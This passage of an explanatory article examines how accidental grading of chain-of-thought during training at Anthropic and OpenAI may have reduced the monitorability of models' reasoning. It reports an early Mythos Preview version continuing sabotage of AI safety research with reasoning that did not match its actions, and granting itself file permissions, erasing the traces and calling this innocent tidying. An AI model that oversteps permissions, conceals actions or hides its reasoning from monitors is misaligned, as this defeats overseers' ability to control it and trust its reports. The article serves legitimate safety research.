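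Redwood also noted that Anthropic's case for the safety of Mythos Preview didn't rely much on CoT monitoring, so protecting the CoT was not among its top priorities. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic conceding that errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation showed a standard of rigour "that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

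### Whether the graders reacted to the reasoning

An exposed CoT affects training only if it changes the grader's score. Suppose a model is filling in a spreadsheet and writes in its CoT that the totals don't add up, so it will type in the expected figure. A program that compares the finished spreadsheet with a stored answer gives the same score whatever the CoT contains. A language model that reads the whole transcript might lower the score because of the admission. Training would then favor typing in the figure without mentioning it.

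One reader of Redwood's post thought the 8% error probably had no effect. The reader argued that in training on computer use and office work, the reward depends only on whether the model completed a task that a grader can verify. The model's reasoning would affect the reward only in other kinds of training, such as teaching a model not to lie to users.

Another reader thought the graders quite likely did respond to the reasoning. Developers often judge a transcript partly against their general rules for the model's behaviour, and a stated intention to misbehave would naturally score worse under those rules. Even a grader told to consider only whether the task was complete might penalise a model that said it would cheat.

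Neither reader cited the graders' instructions, which could settle much of the argument. The second reader's case is stronger if the graders were language models, because a model told to judge the result may still be influenced by a confession it has just read. If the graders were programs checking a file, the first reader is right.

In Redwood Research's post, Ryan Greenblatt suspected that these errors were not the main problem. He guessed that Anthropic's models write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's training had in effect selected for this. But he attributed most of it to feedback spillover. In his view, the models don't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the output, and sometimes think in the output, where graders are supposed to look. The examples that teach a model to reason before reinforcement learning begins may also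 show it acting on thoughts it never wrote down.

Greenblatt expected training against the CoT to reduce propensity much more than necessity.

### A mismatch between reasoning and actions

The system card for Mythos Preview contains a result that looks like damage from grading the model's reasoning. Outside testers had the model act as an AI research agent and continue transcripts in which the agent had already taken small steps to compromise AI safety research. The model sometimes actively continued the sabotage, and in those cases the testers checked whether its outputs were faithful to its reasoning.

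| Model | Continued the sabotage (% of tests) | Reasoning did not match (% of continuations) | Both (% of tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 12 | 65 | 7.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 5 | 0.15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 8 | 0.32 |

The last column is the product of the other two. A later version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of tests, but Anthropic gives no separate mismatch rate for that version.

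The 65% therefore describes about one test in eight, and in all of those tests someone else had started the sabotage. When the testers gave the model research tasks with no sabotage under way, it never compromised the work. Anthropic points out that a deployed model would face this situation only if it had already begun sabotaging research itself. It also reports that Mythos Preview's reasoning generally predicts its behaviour, more so than in earlier models. This general claim is compatible with the 65%, which comes from a rare and artificial situation.

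Exposure to the 8% error can't by itself explain why the mismatch was more common in Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same error in their training, and Opus 4.6 had the earlier one as well, yet the mismatch was rare in both. The error could still have contributed if Mythos Preview had many more graded episodes in total, or if a more capable model learns more from each one. If graders marked down talk of misbehaviour in office tasks, the model could have learned to keep quiet about sabotage in research. The 2026 experiments on small Qwen models showed that concealment does spread in this way.

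Greater capability may let models reason without writing it down, even if their chains of thought were never graded. During early testing, Anthropic found Mythos Preview substantially better than its predecessor at reasoning within a single pass through the network, and warned that this made unwritten strategic thinking more plausible. Continuing a plan that is already written out also takes little reasoning, so a model could do it while writing about something else.

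The mismatch may also come from the test's design. The model continues a transcript whose reasoning and actions may be unlike its own, and models may differ in how they handle this. Anthropic regards the result as a fairly narrow vulnerability to transcripts of this kind. In a separate test of destructive actions, Anthropic had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 continue transcripts from both models, and the size of the difference between the two depended heavily on which model had produced the transcripts.

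The figures for the older models may also rest on very few cases, since Anthropic gives percentages without counts. If the testers ran 1,000 transcripts per model, Opus 4.6 would have continued the sabotage in 30 of them, and a 5% mismatch rate would be one or two transcripts. That uncertainty is too small to explain a jump to 65%, but it makes the exact ratio between the models meaningless.

Evaluation awareness is a less likely explanation for the mismatch. The testers asked each model to distinguish real deployment data from transcripts generated by the continuation test's software. Mythos Preview, which had the larger mismatch, was right 74% of the time, compared with 80% for Opus 4.6, so it was no better at spotting the test.

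Other evidence comes from Mythos Preview's activations, which revealed thoughts missing from its text. According to Transformer, Anthropic's interpretability tools suggested that the model suspected a test without saying so in about 29% of behavioural testing transcripts. In one case, an early version gave itself permission to edit a file, then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. A tool that translates activations into words described the same step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

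Grading may have taught the model to leave things out in these cases, but ordinary omission would explain them equally well. Earlier models showed such omission when they used a hint without mentioning it. Anthropic would need a version of Mythos Preview trained without the error to tell the two explanations apart.

### OpenAI's graders

In its post on Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' CoTs free of such pressure, partly because those models seemed quite willing to write about their intent to misbehave. OpenAI later found that it had made the same mistake.

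OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on the CoT and used it to scan past runs. In some of them, the language models that graded transcripts had read the reasoning, and their scores contributed to the reward. OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its report, and in May 2026 Redwood published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

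As its main evidence, OpenAI compared graders that could see the CoT with graders that couldn't, and found that access to the CoT had no easily measured effect on the rewards. The two kinds of grader agreed with each other about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. The argument about Anthropic's graders lacked this sort of comparison.

OpenAI also tracked the monitorability score developed by Guan and colleagues, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the grading had not affected the score. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, in which the affected grader had scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts, including the reasoning).

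Redwood's reviewer judged that this evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident had added about deploying the models. For example, if news of the incident had raised someone's estimate of some risk from 10% to 15%, the investigation would lower it to 11%.

How reassuring the evidence is also depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found the case very reasonable if one assumes that the unexplained details would support it. Without that assumption, the case looked somewhat weaker, because in several places OpenAI said something was fine without sharing the evidence. A reader who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively should not be convinced at all. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

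### What a steady score can miss

Redwood Research gives an example of serious harm that both lines of evidence would miss. Suppose that in 0.1% of the trajectories the affected grader scored, the model mentioned a misaligned goal of gaining power. Suppose also that the grader lowered the reward in those cases and nowhere else. The share of all trajectories affected would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

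or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as large, which is a slip.) Over the run, the model could learn not to mention the goal. Its other reasoning would stay the same, and so would its monitorability score.

Comparing the graders would probably miss this too. Graders with slightly different prompts might disagree in 3% of cases, so an effect in 0.1% of cases would disappear among the ordinary disagreements.

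OpenAI may already know that nothing like this happened. Staff or monitoring models may have read enough transcripts to notice if one in a thousand mentioned such an alarming goal. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. A model that stopped mentioning something milder would be harder to notice.

The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that grading had suppressed talk of power-seeking or similarly concerning matters. Even if it had, the immediate danger would be limited, because a model that set out to do damage would probably still reveal the plan in its CoT while working on it. But developers would learn less about the model's goals. They might unknowingly deploy a misaligned model, and its outputs could then enter the training data of later models and make them misaligned too.

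### The size of the dose

The grading affected a small percentage of an enormous amount of training. To compare it with published experiments, one needs the amount of training in which the CoT actually changed the reward. Redwood Research estimates an upper limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking by multiplying three numbers:

- 10 trillion tokens in the whole run, which is the reviewer's guess, since OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive
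- 1.5% of trajectories scored by the affected grader
- 1% of those in which seeing the CoT changed the score, an effect small enough for OpenAI's comparison to have missed

The affected grader would have scored 150 billion tokens, and the CoT would have changed the reward for 1.5 billion of them:

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1,500,000,000

Roger's attempt to train a model to reason illegibly, one of the longer small-scale experiments, generated about one billion tokens. The reviewer thought it plausible that OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning involved more training than the total used in almost all research on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. OpenAI's model was also more capable.

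The estimate of 1.5 billion tokens is deliberately high. It assumes that the 1.5% applies to the entire run, although the grading may have occurred in only part of it. It also assumes that whenever the CoT changed a score, it moved it from the top of the scale to the bottom. If the change were one point on a ten-point scale, the dose would be about 150 million tokens. The dose would also be ten times smaller if the CoT changed 0.1% of scores rather than 1%. The reviewer thought an effect that small was quite possible, even after OpenAI's comparison had made larger ones unlikely.

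Such calculations assume that a weak influence on many trajectories has the same effect as a strong influence on a few. If the CoT accounts for one ten-thousandth as much variation in the reward as everything else does, training on a billion trajectories should change the CoT about as much as training on 100,000 in which the CoT alone determines the reward. The reviewer derived this from the simplest form of reinforcement learning with small updates. He knew of no strong evidence against it, but thought frontier training teams probably knew much more about the question.

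A small experiment that penalises every CoT can put as much total training pressure on the CoT as a frontier run that penalises one in 10,000. So we can't rank the 8% at Anthropic and the 1.5% at OpenAI by total pressure without knowing how long the runs were and how strongly the graders reacted.

The power-seeking example shows how a tiny fraction of trajectories might matter. A run of 10 trillion tokens would contain a billion trajectories if they averaged 10,000 tokens each. If the goal was mentioned and penalised in 15 of every million, the run would include 15,000 such penalties. Roger and Greenblatt taught GPT-3.5-Turbo its election code with only 2,000 examples, though demonstrations teach a model more directly than penalties do. Fifteen thousand penalties could be enough to remove a remark that the model rarely made and never needed for its tasks.

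OpenAI ran several experiments that deliberately put pressure on the CoT to measure how the amount of pressure affected the reasoning. It found that different amounts of reinforcement learning did not change various properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model. Redwood Research found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested.

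But a model may learn to drop an occasional remark about its goals much sooner than it learns to sound confident throughout. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties of that kind. He also asked OpenAI to replace the assumed 1% with a direct measurement of the graders' sensitivity. This would be the average difference between rewards given with and without seeing the CoT, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training.

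Model size also complicates the comparison. Schulz and colleagues found that a large model can quickly learn a code that a smaller one never learns, so an amount of training that does nothing to a small model may be enough to change a large one. Failed attempts with small models are therefore weak evidence that accidental grading of frontier models is harmless.

### What the policy leaves out

Hiding the CoT from graders removes only one source of pressure on it. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model could inherit a predecessor's habit of omitting thoughts even if no grader ever saw the new model's reasoning. One reader added that a new model might omit thoughts even if its predecessor was undamaged, because training on tidy examples of reasoning might teach it that its CoT should look respectable.

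The reviewer thought it very plausible that inherited habits and feedback spillover had more effect than the small amount of accidental grading. He therefore thought it was a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too much on preventing CoT grading.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase CoT controllability, which supports this concern. Improving a base model's text prediction makes it more capable without a CoT, as do some architecture changes. A developer could therefore enforce the ban on grading CoTs perfectly and still produce a less monitorable model.

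OpenAI now also evaluates monitorability directly, during training and again before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These evaluations could catch a broad decline in monitorability, whatever its cause, but a model that had stopped making one rare kind of remark could still pass.
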